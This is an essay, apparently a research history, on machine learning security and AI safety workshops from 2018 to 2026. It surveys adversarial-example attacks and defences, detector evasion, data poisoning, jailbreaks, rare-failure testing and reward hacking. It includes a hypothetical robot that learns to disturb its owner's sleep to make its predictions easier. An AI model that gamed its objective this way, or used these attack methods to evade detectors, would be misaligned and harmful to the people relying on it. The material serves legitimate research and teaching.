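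Real attackers can often choose their targets, so the average effort per picture overstates how hard an attack is. They don't know in advance which pictures are easy, but Evans found that a simple greedy rule worked well. To find 20 adversarial photographs, an attacker who followed the rule needed 1.3 times as many queries as one who already knew the easiest targets. An attacker who chose at random needed 3.9 times as many. For an attacker who could see inside the model, the corresponding ratios were 1.2 and 20. A defence that doubles the average effort may therefore do little to protect the pictures an attacker would choose.

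### A defence that fits the definition too well

Evans used feature squeezing, a defence his own group had built on the distance definition, to show how a definition can lead to defences as well as attacks. If an attacker may only make small changes, a defender can blur small differences away and see whether the model's answer changes. One squeezer reduces the number of brightness levels. With only two levels, black and white, pixels at 0.48 and 0.45 both become black, so an attacker's change from one to the other disappears. The detector compares the model's answers to the original and squeezed pictures, and flags the picture if they differ by more than a set amount.

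On handwritten digits, the detector caught 98.2% of adversarial examples, with false alarms on fewer than 4% of ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it caught 85%, with fewer than 5% false alarms. These figures are for an attacker who does not know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it and searched for pictures that would fool both the model and the detector succeeded up to 68% of the time on digits with no limit on the size of the change, and up to 6% of the time under the usual limit.

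The 6% depends on a limit that Evans had just called unnatural, so it is a less impressive result for the defence than it looks. He then conjectured that for any attack limited by distance, some squeezer can accurately detect its adversarial examples, though he called this conjecture "vacuous" himself. One reason to agree is that the defender gets to pick the squeezer after seeing the attack. His list of other possible squeezers included thermometer encoding, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had broken in February.

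Evans's virtual machine could decide automatically whether a PDF was still malicious, but he had no equally practical oracle for images, because only a person can say what a picture shows. His argument is therefore most convincing for malware and harder to act on in image recognition, where most of the research was. Among the workshop's papers, he counted six that used the distance definition and three that used the oracle definition.

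He also compared the field with older areas of security. Cryptographers specify how much computing power an attacker has and expect proofs. Researchers in system security describe an attacker's abilities and motives, and proofs are common. In adversarial machine learning, he noted, the threat model was often just "white-box" or "black-box", which describes only what the attacker knows.

At NIPS in December 2017, Ali Rahimi had compared machine learning to alchemy. Evans pointed out that alchemists had a testable goal, an established theory and careful laboratory methods. They were wrong, but they led the way to modern chemistry. His closing slides applied the Trojan test to academic research, where conferences judge a paper "awesome" but its real worth to systems and society is an open question. The point of his title seems to be that the topic of adversarial examples might itself be getting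 past its reviewers for the wrong reasons.

### Carlini on progress, in 2019 and afterwards

Carlini, who had moved to Google by then, spoke at the second workshop, in 2019. He wrote in his abstract that progress is difficult to measure when an adversary is involved, but that the field was undeniably making some. After briefly describing the field's successes, he argued that both attackers and defenders could make faster and more meaningful progress.

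It matters that he addressed attackers as well, because the defences he had broken with Athalye and Wagner had been tested against attacks that were too weak. When a defender tests badly and publishes a defence that fails, somebody else has to spend time breaking it. The field can produce many papers this way without learning how to build a robust model, which is close to what Evans had feared the year before.

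Carlini was much gloomier when he returned in 2024 with a keynote called "We are not prepared". According to IEEE's *7th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2024), he said that after a decade of research, no model could classify handwritten digits altered by an attacker more accurately than LeNet-5, a network from the 1990s, could classify unaltered ones. For ImageNet photographs the equivalent was AlexNet, from 2012. Researchers had become much better at making attacks practical but had made considerably less progress on defences. He also complained that leading conferences still accepted "obviously incorrect" defences, including the Symposium on Security and Privacy, which hosted the workshop.

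The two talks are compatible, since attacks can improve quickly while defences barely improve. The 2019 talk may have been meant to make defenders test their work more strictly, but five years later Carlini evidently thought that many of them had not done so.

### Unintended failure in the programmes

No title or published talk abstract in the DLS programmes from 2018 to 2022 mentions reward hacking, long-term risk or making a system pursue its designers' goals. Only a few mention failures that occur without an attacker.

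In a 2020 keynote, Wieland Brendel of the Tübingen AI Center connected adversarial examples with a much larger class of failures that he called shortcut learning, in which a machine exploits a shortcut in the way people have set the task. For example, if every wolf in a collection of photographs stands in snow, a network can learn to recognise snow instead of wolves and still score perfectly. Brendel warned that such shortcuts are extremely difficult, and sometimes impossible, to detect with test data from the same source as the training data, because they work there too. He recommended testing on different kinds of data, including adversarial examples.

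A safety researcher would recognise this as closely related to reward hacking. Brendel even spoke of aligning tasks, data, learning methods and network designs, though he meant aligning them with the human visual system, and his subject was object recognition. Although he was speaking at a security workshop, he treated attacks as a symptom of a failure that occurs even without an attacker. He therefore wanted to close the gap between how machines and people see, whereas Evans wanted a better account of the adversary.

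The other clear example is a 2021 paper by Brody Kutt and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its title refers to robustness on out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, content, which is the problem of distribution shift.

Two panels had titles broad enough to include safety. In 2021 the panellists discussed what machine learning needs "beyond deep learning security" to be trustworthy, but the programme lists the session as a privacy panel. In 2022 there was one panel on security in trustworthy AI and another on privacy (IEEE, 2022). The organisers widened the workshop's subject towards privacy in these years.

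### From 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the organisers renamed the meeting the Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop. IEEE's *6th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2023) lists Dan Hendrycks, a member of the safety community from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, on a panel about security in generative AI with Eric Wong, who had shared the defence prize at NIPS in 2017. In his keynote, Wong argued that adversarial prompts had given adversarial examples the practical importance that critics had doubted, because people were already using such prompts to get around chatbots' safeguards.

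By IEEE's *8th Deep Learning Security and Privacy Workshop* (2025), the organisers had replaced most of their old list of network types. The new deep learning topics included jailbreaks, prompt injection, agents, poisoning, privacy attacks, toxicity, fairness and copyright, but not alignment. The nine computer security topics, from forensics to vulnerability discovery, were the same as in 2020. Wagner gave a keynote on research opportunities such as prompt injection and the security of agents, and Yuan Tian of the University of California, Los Angeles, urged researchers to protect whole systems and their supply chains as well as individual models. The programme had ten full papers and six extended abstracts. Two full papers won best paper awards, one on attacks that reveal whether a text was in a model's training data and one on detecting Android malware with language models.

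The workshop appears to have had no 2026 edition. IEEE (2026) does not include it among the seven workshops listed for 21 May, alongside that year's symposium. The closest in subject is a workshop on secure agents for generative AI.

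## Security workshops inside the machine learning conferences, 2018 and 2019

A year after the two workshops in Long Beach, Nicolas Papernot and Jacob Steinhardt again helped to run a security workshop at NeurIPS. Security in Machine Learning met in Montreal on 7 December 2018, with Papernot as chair and Florian Tramèr as co-chair. NeurIPS's *Workshop on Security in Machine Learning* also lists Kamalika Chaudhuri and Matt Fredrikson as organisers. The 34-member programme committee included Battista Biggio, David Evans and Nicholas Carlini, who had all taken part in AISec or DLS, so the workshop kept its ties to the security community while meeting at a machine learning conference.

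The organisers complained that researchers still knew little about how serious the weaknesses of learned systems were. They blamed this partly on the large attack surface of algorithms designed for benign settings, where training and test data come from the same source. They also blamed a shortage of theory about how models generalise and a lack of reliable confidence estimates. Safety researchers could have made the same complaints about systems that face no attacker.

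### The 2018 call

According to NeurIPS (2018), the organisers invited work on attacks during training, attacks during use (including model stealing), cryptography for machine learning, theory, formal verification and bugs, as well as position papers on new directions. They had added cryptography since the 2017 *Call for Papers* and dropped two topics, case studies of machine learning in cyber security and strategic analysis of misuse. Papers on the dropped topics were still allowed, since the call covered any connection between machine learning and computer security.

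The organisers encouraged authors "to clearly state their threat model" when relevant, to release their code and to take care over research ethics. This was less strict than in 2017, when authors had to make the link to security clear.

The organisers directed privacy papers to "the workshop dedicated to this topic". They did not name it, but they evidently meant the next day's workshop, listed in NeurIPS's *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning* (2018). NIPS's *PPML18* (2018) includes differential privacy and ways to compute on encrypted data among the workshop's topics. AISec's organisers had always treated privacy as part of their subject, but NeurIPS probably had enough privacy researchers to fill a separate one-day workshop.

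### Thirty papers

The organisers accepted 27 papers for the research track, which was for new work of up to four pages, and three for an "encore" track of papers already accepted at other venues. The counts below are based on each paper's title and session. A paper counts as an attack paper if it mainly develops attacks or uses them to test somebody else's defence.

| Subject | Research | Encore | Total |
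|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Provable defences and verification | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Security applications | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Social questions | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other work on robustness | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The attacks targeted malware detectors, speech recognition, systems that answer questions about pictures, and federated learning, among others. Two papers examined a defence called logit pairing. One of them, *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, seems from its title to describe the weakness that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had found in the ICLR defences that February. A paper on evading classifiers "with provable optimality guarantees" also counts as an attack, because its proof is about the attack rather than a defence.

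The three security applications were a malware data set, a method for detecting unknown malware families and a password-guessing program. The only paper on a social question was *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard. Of the ten papers in the last row, five were about why models are vulnerable or what limits robust learning, two proposed defences without claiming a proof, two were about measuring or testing robustness, and one used a backdoor as a watermark for a network.

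Only three of the 30 papers here used machine learning for security, compared with six of nine at AISec and 11 of 21 at DLS in the same year. People who built malware detectors could publish at security conferences, which were a more obvious venue for them than machine learning conferences.

The talks covered a different mix of topics from the papers. Four of the ten talks were about proofs or verification, and only one of the five contributed talks presented an attack, although attacks made up 43% of the accepted papers. The longest slot was for social questions, with danah boyd giving a 45-minute keynote on a "sociotechnical approach" to security. A talk on the law paper followed. Because the organisers chose the speakers, the programme is better evidence of where they wanted the field to go than of what researchers were doing.

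### Why random testing misses rare disasters

Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind gave a contributed talk on *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), which belongs to safety as much as to security. The paper studies how often a trained agent fails catastrophically and how to find such failures before deployment. The problem involves no attacker. One agent drives a simulated racing car and fails if it hits a wall, and the other controls a simulated human body and fails if it falls over.

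The usual test runs the agent from random starting conditions and counts failures. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. A tester therefore has a 37% chance of seeing no failure in 1/*p* runs and about a 14% chance in 2/*p* runs (an appendix to the paper gives more than 50% for 2/*p* runs, which does not follow from its formula). Reducing the chance to 5% takes about 3/*p* runs.

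Testing for rare failures quickly becomes expensive. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. The company would have to drive its car at least 100 million miles to be reasonably sure that it is good enough to deploy.

In the median case, their own humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 runs, after training for somewhat under 300,000 runs. A tester who ran it 300,000 times would still have a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls. Testers usually stop much sooner, and with 30,000 runs the chance is 76%.

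### How the search works

Uesato and colleagues wanted to spend their runs on the starting conditions most likely to cause a failure. They trained a small neural network to predict the agent's chance of failing from a given start, which is a track shape for the car and a standing pose for the humanoid. Asking the network for a prediction costs almost nothing compared with running the agent. The search then goes as follows:

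1. Draw many starting conditions at random, 1,000 for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid.
2. Pick the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
3. Run the agent from there.
4. If it doesn't fail, draw a new set and repeat.

The predictor is hard to train because it needs examples of failure, and a good agent rarely fails. At one fall in 110,000 runs, even 300,000 runs would yield only about three falls. The predictor was therefore trained on records of the agent's own training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. The predictor also receives a number for how far training had progressed, so it can account for later versions being better.

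This works if the weak and strong versions find the same starts difficult. Suppose the early agent fails on 20% of sharp bends and 2% of gentle ones, and the finished agent fails a thousand times less often on both. The early agent then provides a thousand times as many failures to learn from. The predictor may badly misjudge how often the finished agent fails, but it will still rank sharp bends as riskier than gentle ones, and the search needs only the ranking. If the finished agent has a weakness that its predecessors lacked, the predictor cannot learn about it from these records.

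| Median results | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time to find a failure, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time for guided search, including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

Across five agents in each setting, the median reduction in runs was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The time savings were smaller, 27-fold and 61-fold, because training the predictor takes longer than the search.

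They also tried the simpler method of rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This usually beat random testing on the humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five agents because that agent had learned to handle those conditions, though it could still fall under others.

### From finding a failure to estimating the risk

A tester who deliberately picks difficult starts will see far too many failures for the raw count to reflect the risk in normal use. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this with importance sampling, a standard statistical method that gives each failure less weight the more the tester over-sampled that kind of start.

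For example, suppose that one start in 100 is hard, and that the agent fails on a tenth of the hard starts and never on the others. Its true failure rate is 0.1%. In 1,000 random runs, the tester expects one failure and has a 37% chance of seeing none. If the tester instead begins half the runs from hard starts, about 50 failures should occur. Hard starts now appear 50 times as often as in random runs, so each failure counts as a fiftieth of a failure. The total is one failure in 1,000 runs, or 0.1%, and the estimate is much steadier because it rests on about 50 failures.

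The paper proves that the best plan is to sample each starting condition in proportion to its normal frequency times the square root of its chance of failure. Using the predictor's guesses for that chance, the method needed 750 driving runs to estimate the true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 11,000 for random testing. On the humanoid it needed 15,000 runs, compared with 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold gains are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because the tester has to cover every important kind of failure.

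A mistaken predictor does the most harm when it rates dangerous starts as safe. If the example included a second kind of hard start, as common and as dangerous as the first but rated as safe, the true failure rate would be 0.2%. The tester would make only about five runs on the second kind and would have a 60% chance of seeing no failure there. In that case, the estimate would be near 0.1%, half the true rate. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they note that a predictor trained on weak agents tends to overestimate danger, and that testers can run random testing alongside the search with at most twice as many runs.

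They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not identify the safest of those. The guided method selected a version more than three times as reliable. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the last version was not a safe default.

Amodei and colleagues would have called these failures accidents, and the testing method came from the study of rare events. The paper fits a security workshop because its tester looks for the worst case, as an attacker would. Unlike an attacker who invents strange inputs, however, the tester may use only starting conditions that could occur in normal operation. The simulator also shows whether a failure is real, which Evans had no automatic way to determine for images. Uesato and colleagues recommended simulated agents to researchers on adversarial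 examples for this reason.

The results come from two simulated tasks in which earlier versions failed in similar ways. Even if we optimistically assume that a 34-fold saving would carry over to the imaginary car company, the company would still have to drive about three million miles. Unlike a certified defence, a search that finds no failures does not guarantee that there are none.

### Two workshops at ICML 2019

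On 14 June 2019, ICML in Long Beach held two workshops for people interested in how models handle bad inputs. *Security and Privacy of Machine Learning* (ICML, 2019) began with the manipulation and misuse of models, which it described as a danger to "public safety and user privacy". *Uncertainty & Robustness in Deep Learning* (ICML, 2019) began with inputs from outside the training data, and gave the example of a network trained to read handwritten digits that confidently assigns a digit to a picture of a cat.

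| | Security and Privacy of Machine Learning | Uncertainty & Robustness in Deep Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting problem | People who manipulate or misuse models | Inputs unlike the training data |
| Attackers | Behind most of the 12 topics | "Security" is one of eight topics; another puts adversarial perturbations beside corruptions and distribution shift |
| Privacy | Differential privacy, privacy-preserving generative models | Not listed |
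| Confidence estimates | Not listed | Calibration, types of uncertainty, probabilistic networks |
| Applications mentioned | Online content, finance, autonomous vehicles | Self-driving cars, medicine, robotics |

The uncertainty workshop continued the work of the Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild series. Tom Dietterich, an organiser of that series in 2016, and Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, were invited speakers. Like Steinhardt and Weller before them, the organisers treated an attack as one of the ways an input could be unusual.

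Calibration is a good example of what that grouping hides. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 900 of every 1,000 predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right. A hospital could plan around the 100 errors. But an attacker who can work out what those 100 inputs have in common will send only inputs of that kind, and the model will then be wrong every time while still 90% confident.

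Security researchers could also use better confidence estimates, and the Montreal organisers had listed the lack of them as a cause of vulnerability. Six months later, the subject was missing from the security workshop's call for papers but was a main theme of the separate workshop in Hall B.

The security organisers brought privacy back into their workshop. Judging by titles, six of the 33 posters were about privacy, compared with none of the 30 papers in Montreal. The call also listed the detection of sybils (fake accounts that one person controls) and the manipulation of crowd-sourcing systems, but no poster title mentions either, and none concerns malware, spam or intrusions. The organisers did not ask for a threat model this time, but they hoped to reach a consensus on a "rigorous framework" for describing attacks.

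Several people from the safety workshops had posters at the security workshop. Steinhardt and Percy Liang, with Pang Wei Koh, presented data poisoning attacks that get past data cleaning. Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch poster in Barcelona, co-wrote *Adversarial Policies*, on attacks against reinforcement learning. Both subjects would also have suited a safety workshop, but the researchers chose to present them as security.

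### A conference of their own

Papers at both security workshops were non-archival and at most four pages long, and authors had a decision within about two weeks of the deadline. In *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (May 2022), Papernot invited papers of up to 12 pages for a new three-day conference, known as SaTML. He and Patrick McDaniel were its programme co-chairs and come closest to being its named founders, though a steering committee was also involved. The first meeting took place in Raleigh, North Carolina, from 8 to 10 February 2023. Reviewers had more than two months, and IEEE published the papers in formal proceedings.

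Papernot saw the conference as the successor to the workshops. Wyllie (2024), in *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*, quotes him at the second meeting, in Toronto, as pleased that the community which began at workshops and conferences should "now have its own home". Sierra Wyllie was his student and her account is friendly, but the papers at the first meeting also show this continuity. Evans, Carlini, Chaudhuri and Bo Li, an organiser of the 2017 workshop, all had papers there, as did Daniel Lowd, who had studied how to reverse engineer spam filters with Meek in the early days of the field.

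The scope was wider than that of the workshops. Papernot's call described the subject as the vulnerabilities "inherent to ML systems" and the robustness of algorithms. Its 11 areas of interest included attacks, defences, verification and privacy, but also fairness, accountability, transparency and interpretability. "Trustworthy" was a convenient word for this mixture because a system can lose people's trust by leaking their data or treating them unfairly, as well as by being hacked.

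The proceedings cover a broad range of subjects. IEEE (2023) lists 40 papers, of which 12 were in the two sessions on integrity, the conference's term for resistance to attacks during training and use. Fairness had four papers, privacy five and verification five. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had organised the Aligned AI workshop, co-wrote a survey on interpreting the inner workings of neural networks. One verification paper applied a security researcher's tools to a safety subject, certified robustness against "real-world distribution shifts". No title mentions alignment or reward hacking.

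Safety was a minor topic in SaTML's call for papers from the start. In 2022, one of the 11 areas was "Securely and safely integrating ML into systems". According to IEEE, the organisers shortened this to "Secure and safe machine learning in practice" for the 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, where it was the only one of nine topics to mention safety. IEEE's announcement of the 2026 meeting in Munich lists the same topic and summarises the subject as the "security, privacy, and fairness" of learning algorithms and systems. BIFOLD's *SaTML 2026 Conference Contributions* (2026) names the programme chairs as Konrad Rieck, a security researcher, and Rachel Cummings of Columbia University.

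Neither list included alignment, reward hacking or the supervision of capable systems. Both lists were explicitly open-ended, and authors could submit such work under the general heading. But AISec's 2026 call invited it much more directly, with a separate heading for safety.

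## Two meanings of safety in 2019: SafeML at ICLR and SafeAI at AAAI

Two new safety workshops met in 2019. SafeAI took place in Honolulu on 27 January, alongside AAAI, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, and SafeML in New Orleans on 6 May, alongside ICLR. Ian Goodfellow gave an invited talk at both. Both groups of organisers wanted to connect work on existing systems with work on more advanced ones. SafeML's organisers were mainly interested in how a learned model behaves, while SafeAI's wanted to know how engineers could build and approve a whole machine with learned parts, such as a car.

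### SafeML's three areas

Four of SafeML's eight organisers worked at DeepMind, including Viktoriya Krakovna. Another organiser, Adrian Weller, had run Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild with Jacob Steinhardt. Krakovna (2019) wrote in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that one of the main goals was to bring together near-term and long-term safety researchers.

The organisers divided safety into specification, robustness and assurance. They took the division from Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini's post, which opened DeepMind's safety research blog in September 2018. Krakovna, under the user name Vika, announced the launch in a short notice (Vika, 2018). In ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning*, the organisers listed 11 topics under the three headings, each with questions.

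| Area | Topic | What the organisers asked |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Reward hacking | How can we find gaps between the stated reward and the intended one, or build systems that don't exploit them? |
| | Side effects | How can we give agents a reason to avoid needless disruption without creating new bad incentives? |
| | Fairness | How can we keep prejudice and sampling bias in the data out of the system? |
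| Robustness | Adaptation | How can a system detect changes in its environment, and how should it act in a radically new one? |
| | Verification | How can we check meaningful properties of large systems? |
| | Worst-case robustness | Can we train systems that never do extremely badly, or put a limit on the probability? |
| | Safe exploration | Can an agent avoid catastrophic failure even while it is learning? |
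| Assurance | Interpretability | How can we tell before deployment that a system works as intended, without a formal specification? |
| | Monitoring | How can we see whether a large system is performing well, and diagnose its faults? |
| | Privacy | How can we stop a system revealing sensitive information about people in its training data? |
| | Interruptibility | How can we keep a system safe when being interrupted costs it reward? |

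The organisers did not mention attackers in any of their questions, although they named security as one of five fields they wanted to draw on, together with reinforcement learning, formal verification, value alignment and fairness. Even the privacy question leaves out whoever is extracting the information. The Reliable Machine Learning organisers, by contrast, had listed adversaries among the threats to robustness.

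Worst-case robustness comes closest. If a designer could prove that a model doesn't fail on any input in some set, no attacker limited to that set could make it fail, whatever their goal. In that sense the worst case is a stricter standard than a threat model. But designers seldom have such a proof, and without one they need to know how much effort an attack would take and what the attacker would gain.

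The *Safe Machine Learning* tutorial at ICML a month later used the same three areas. Its abstract describes robustness as coping with new data and "responding to adversarial inputs", which explicitly includes attacks. But the presenters concentrated on specification, particularly fairness and the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, and treated both as cases where the objective is only a substitute for what people want. For example, a hiring system trained on past decisions learns to imitate them, including their prejudices, although the employer wanted good hires. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later sorted safety problems into the same three categories in a series of briefs.

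### A robot that makes its own task easier

SafeML had one contributed talk in each area. For specification, David Krueger presented a paper on meta-learning, in which one algorithm adjusts how another learns. He wrote it with Tegan Maharaj, Shane Legg and Jan Leike. In Krakovna's example, a household robot has to predict whether its owner will want coffee. It could wake the owner early, which would make the prediction easier.

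Suppose the owner wants coffee on 60% of mornings after a good night's sleep and on every morning after a bad one, and the robot always predicts coffee. If its learning algorithm uses only each day's result, the robot has no reason to disturb the owner's sleep, because doing so improves only the next day's prediction. Now suppose an outer algorithm runs several robots for 30 days each and copies the settings of the one with the best total. A robot that lets its owner sleep gets about 18 predictions right. One that disturbs its owner every night gets nearly 30, so the outer algorithm copies its settings, even though the task is the same.

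Krueger and others returned to the subject in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the learner does not respond to it. Hidden incentives can be useful, since the first robot in the example behaves well only because its learning algorithm ignores tomorrow. They are dangerous when designers don't know about them and make a seemingly harmless change that reveals them, such as adding meta-learning. The paper proposed "unit tests", small experiments that show whether a learning algorithm hides or reveals such incentives.

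The paper fits awkwardly into the three areas. Distribution shift usually belongs under robustness, as something that happens to a system. Here the system causes the shift because its objective rewards doing so, so the shift is also a specification problem. Leike had worked with Stuart Armstrong on a related problem for the Barcelona workshop, in which an agent influences what it learns about its own reward.

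### Mazes and readable gradients

On robustness, Avraham Ruderman presented a search for situations in which a trained agent fails. Testers usually report an agent's average performance over many settings, and in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues asked whether the choice of settings hides weaknesses. Suppose a maze generator produces a nearly empty maze once in 10,000 draws. An agent that always fails in such mazes loses only 0.01 percentage points of its average success rate, so a tester looking at the average will not notice. Searching for the worst setting finds these cases directly. According to Krakovna, the surprises included agents that failed to find the goal in simple mazes.

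Four of the paper's eight authors had worked on the study of rare failures at the Montreal security workshop five months earlier. Uesato and colleagues wanted to know how often an agent fails under normal conditions, while Ruderman and colleagues suspected that the standard conditions were biased. The two methods are similar, and neither involves an attacker. The four researchers evidently saw no problem with taking one to a security workshop and the other to a safety workshop.

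The assurance paper, *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), by Beomsu Kim, Junghoon Seo and Taegyun Jeon, was about adversarial training, a defence against attacks. Researchers often try to explain an image classifier's answer by using the gradient to map which pixels affect it most. For an ordinary network the map tends to look like noise. It is easier to read after adversarial training, and Kim, Seo and Jeon tried to explain why.

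A simple linear classifier gives a rough idea of how this can happen, though deep networks are more complicated. Suppose that cat pictures are on average 0.4 brighter than dog pictures at one pixel, where the cat's ear is, and 0.02 brighter at each of 100 background pixels. Ordinary training will use the background, because its small differences add up to 100 × 0.02 = 2, five times the difference at the ear. Now suppose an attacker can change every pixel by up to 0.05, and darkens the cats and brightens the dogs. This reduces each difference by 0.1. The ear still separates the two animals by 0.3, but the difference at each background pixel is now −0.08, which indicates the wrong animal. A classifier trained on the altered pictures therefore learns to ignore the background, and a map of its important pixels shows an ear.

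Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) tried the opposite direction in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, training networks to have interpretable gradients. They found that this made the networks more robust to adversarial changes. So a method from SafeML's assurance area helped with a problem from its robustness area, and vice versa.

### Goodfellow on attackers who repeat themselves

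Goodfellow's invited talk, *The case for dynamic defenses against adversarial examples* (2019), dealt with attackers, which the call had not mentioned. He set out the argument that March in *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019). Machine learning researchers usually assume that test examples are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each one is drawn separately from the same source. Goodfellow pointed out that work on adversarial examples had mostly dropped only the assumption of identical distribution. Attackers altered the examples, but researchers still drew the starting pictures at random and measured an average.

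Goodfellow wanted researchers to drop independence as well. His simplest case is the "test set attack", which needs no altered pictures. The attacker sends ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong, then sends that input again and again. If the model's normal error rate is *r*, the attacker needs 1/*r* attempts on average to find a mistake. Out of *m* inputs in total, the share the model gets wrong is then about

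(*m* − 1/*r*) / *m*.

With a 2% error rate, the attacker finds a mistake after about 50 attempts and can then repeat it. If the attacker sends 100 inputs, about half will cause errors, and with 10,000 inputs, 99.5% will. To keep that share to 5% over 10,000 inputs, the model would need a normal error rate of about one in 10,000. Goodfellow thought that for many tasks even the best possible classifier makes more mistakes than that.

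This affects most of the defences security researchers had proposed. Adversarial training does not reduce errors on ordinary pictures and sometimes increases them. A certified defence does not help with an ordinary input that the model already gets wrong. Making the model answer partly at random helps a little, but an attacker can still succeed at least half the time by finding an input that the model usually gets wrong.

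Goodfellow concluded that a fixed model is a "sitting duck" and that models will have to keep changing after deployment. To show how change can help, he described a classifier that remembers every input it has seen and refuses to answer the same one twice. Against this classifier, the test set attack succeeds no more often than the normal error rate. He did not recommend it for real use. A spam filter built this way would refuse to judge the second copy of a newsletter sent to two people. An attacker with a copy of the model could also collect thousands of different mistakes in private and send each one once.

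He used two cases to show how much the attacker's situation matters. In the first, a guard at the door of a secure building photographs visitors, and a face recognition system checks them against a list. Someone trying to get in with specially patterned glasses risks arrest at each failure, so a low average error rate deters attackers unless they can practise on another copy of the system. The second case, a detector of fake videos, is much easier to attack. Attackers can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts, see which one passes and then spread it, and the detector's approval makes it more convincing. Both systems might have the same error rate and the same worst case, so distinguishing them requires a threat model that describes the attacker's aims, risks and opportunities. The SafeML organisers had not asked for a threat model.

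### What the SafeML papers were about

Krakovna reported 35 accepted papers and about 100 people attending. She gave no total for submissions, but wrote that half of those on near-term safety were about adversarial examples. The accepted papers followed the same pattern:

- 14 on adversarial examples
- 5 on interpretability
- 5 on long-term safety or value alignment
- 3 on safe reinforcement learning
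- 3 on other kinds of robustness
- 2 on fairness, 2 on verification and 1 on privacy

The organisers left attacks out of their topics, but 40% of the papers were about them. Some authors came from the security workshops. SafeML's accepted papers include one co-written by David Evans and another on problems caused by the usual definition of robustness as resistance to small input changes, written by a group that included Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and Nicolas Papernot. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who gave the invited talk on specification, co-wrote a paper on adversarial training.

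Long-term researchers were a minority, although the workshop was partly for them. Krakovna put four papers besides Krueger's in this group. Ryan Carey tested quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from its best few options instead of always taking the best. The assistant in the section on NIPS 2017 always chose the disastrous answer if it compared all 10,000 answers. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 100 gives that answer 1% of the time, and its answers have an average true value of about 8.9 out of 10. Carey modified three standard test environments so that the reward an agent saw differed from the true one. In all three, the quantilizing agent earned more true reward than an ordinary reinforcement learner or an agent that only imitated.

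Of the other three papers, Vanessa Kosoy's gave an algorithm that avoids irreversible mistakes by handing some decisions to an adviser. Kenton and colleagues studied how the number of training environments affects an agent's ability to avoid catastrophes in new environments. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a market of private regulators overseen by government. Kenton's paper could easily have counted as near-term robustness, so the line between the two groups depended partly on Krakovna's judgement.

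The panels discussed whether the groups could help each other. Their main conclusion was that better interpretability would help with every safety problem. They also repeated Goodfellow's 2017 comparison between reward hacking and adversarial examples. One caution was that solutions to near-term problems may not transfer to long-term problems that look similar, because a fix for today's systems may be too narrow for value alignment. The panel on research priorities, made up of Goodfellow, Rohin Shah, Ray Jiang and Krakovna, made four recommendations. Two were for security work, on adversarial examples with realistic threat models and on cybersecurity. The others were richer environments for testing value alignment, such as building in Minecraft without touching existing structures, and more input from social scientists on fairness.

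### SafeAI and the engineers

SafeAI's organisers included Huáscar Espinoza of CEA LIST, a French public research institute; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge; and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin, the aerospace and arms company. In the 2019 call, SafeAI described safety as a design principle and planned to examine "AI and safety engineering, jointly with the ethical and legal issues". Safety engineering is the older discipline of preventing deadly accidents in systems such as aircraft, trains and chemical plants.

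Several of SafeAI's 18 topics come from safety engineering, including system architecture, the continuous checking of safety properties, monitoring during operation, liability, and standards and certification. Others come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. SafeAI listed four of that paper's five problems (side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight and distribution shift) and left out safe exploration. SafeML included safe exploration but left out scalable oversight. SafeAI also listed the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with broad abilities like a person's, which SafeML did not name. SafeAI, the engineers' workshop, was therefore more open than SafeML about long-term concerns.

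Safety engineers traditionally start from written requirements, such as that a car must stop for any pedestrian within 40 metres. In a conventional program, they can trace this requirement to particular lines of code and to tests of those lines, then give the evidence to a regulator. A learned pedestrian detector consists of millions of weights fitted to example pictures, so engineers cannot trace the requirement to particular lines, and a test shows only how often the detector errs on pictures like those. Alec Banks and Rob Ashmore's paper on requirements for machine learning, a candidate for SafeAI's best paper award, addressed this problem.

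Sandeep Neema of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave one of the keynotes, on "Assured Autonomy", according to CSER's account of the programme. At a separate workshop on assured autonomy that October, several members of a panel cared less about defining autonomy exactly than about recognising that current verification and certification do not apply well to it, as Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues (2020) reported in *Panel Summaries and Notes*.

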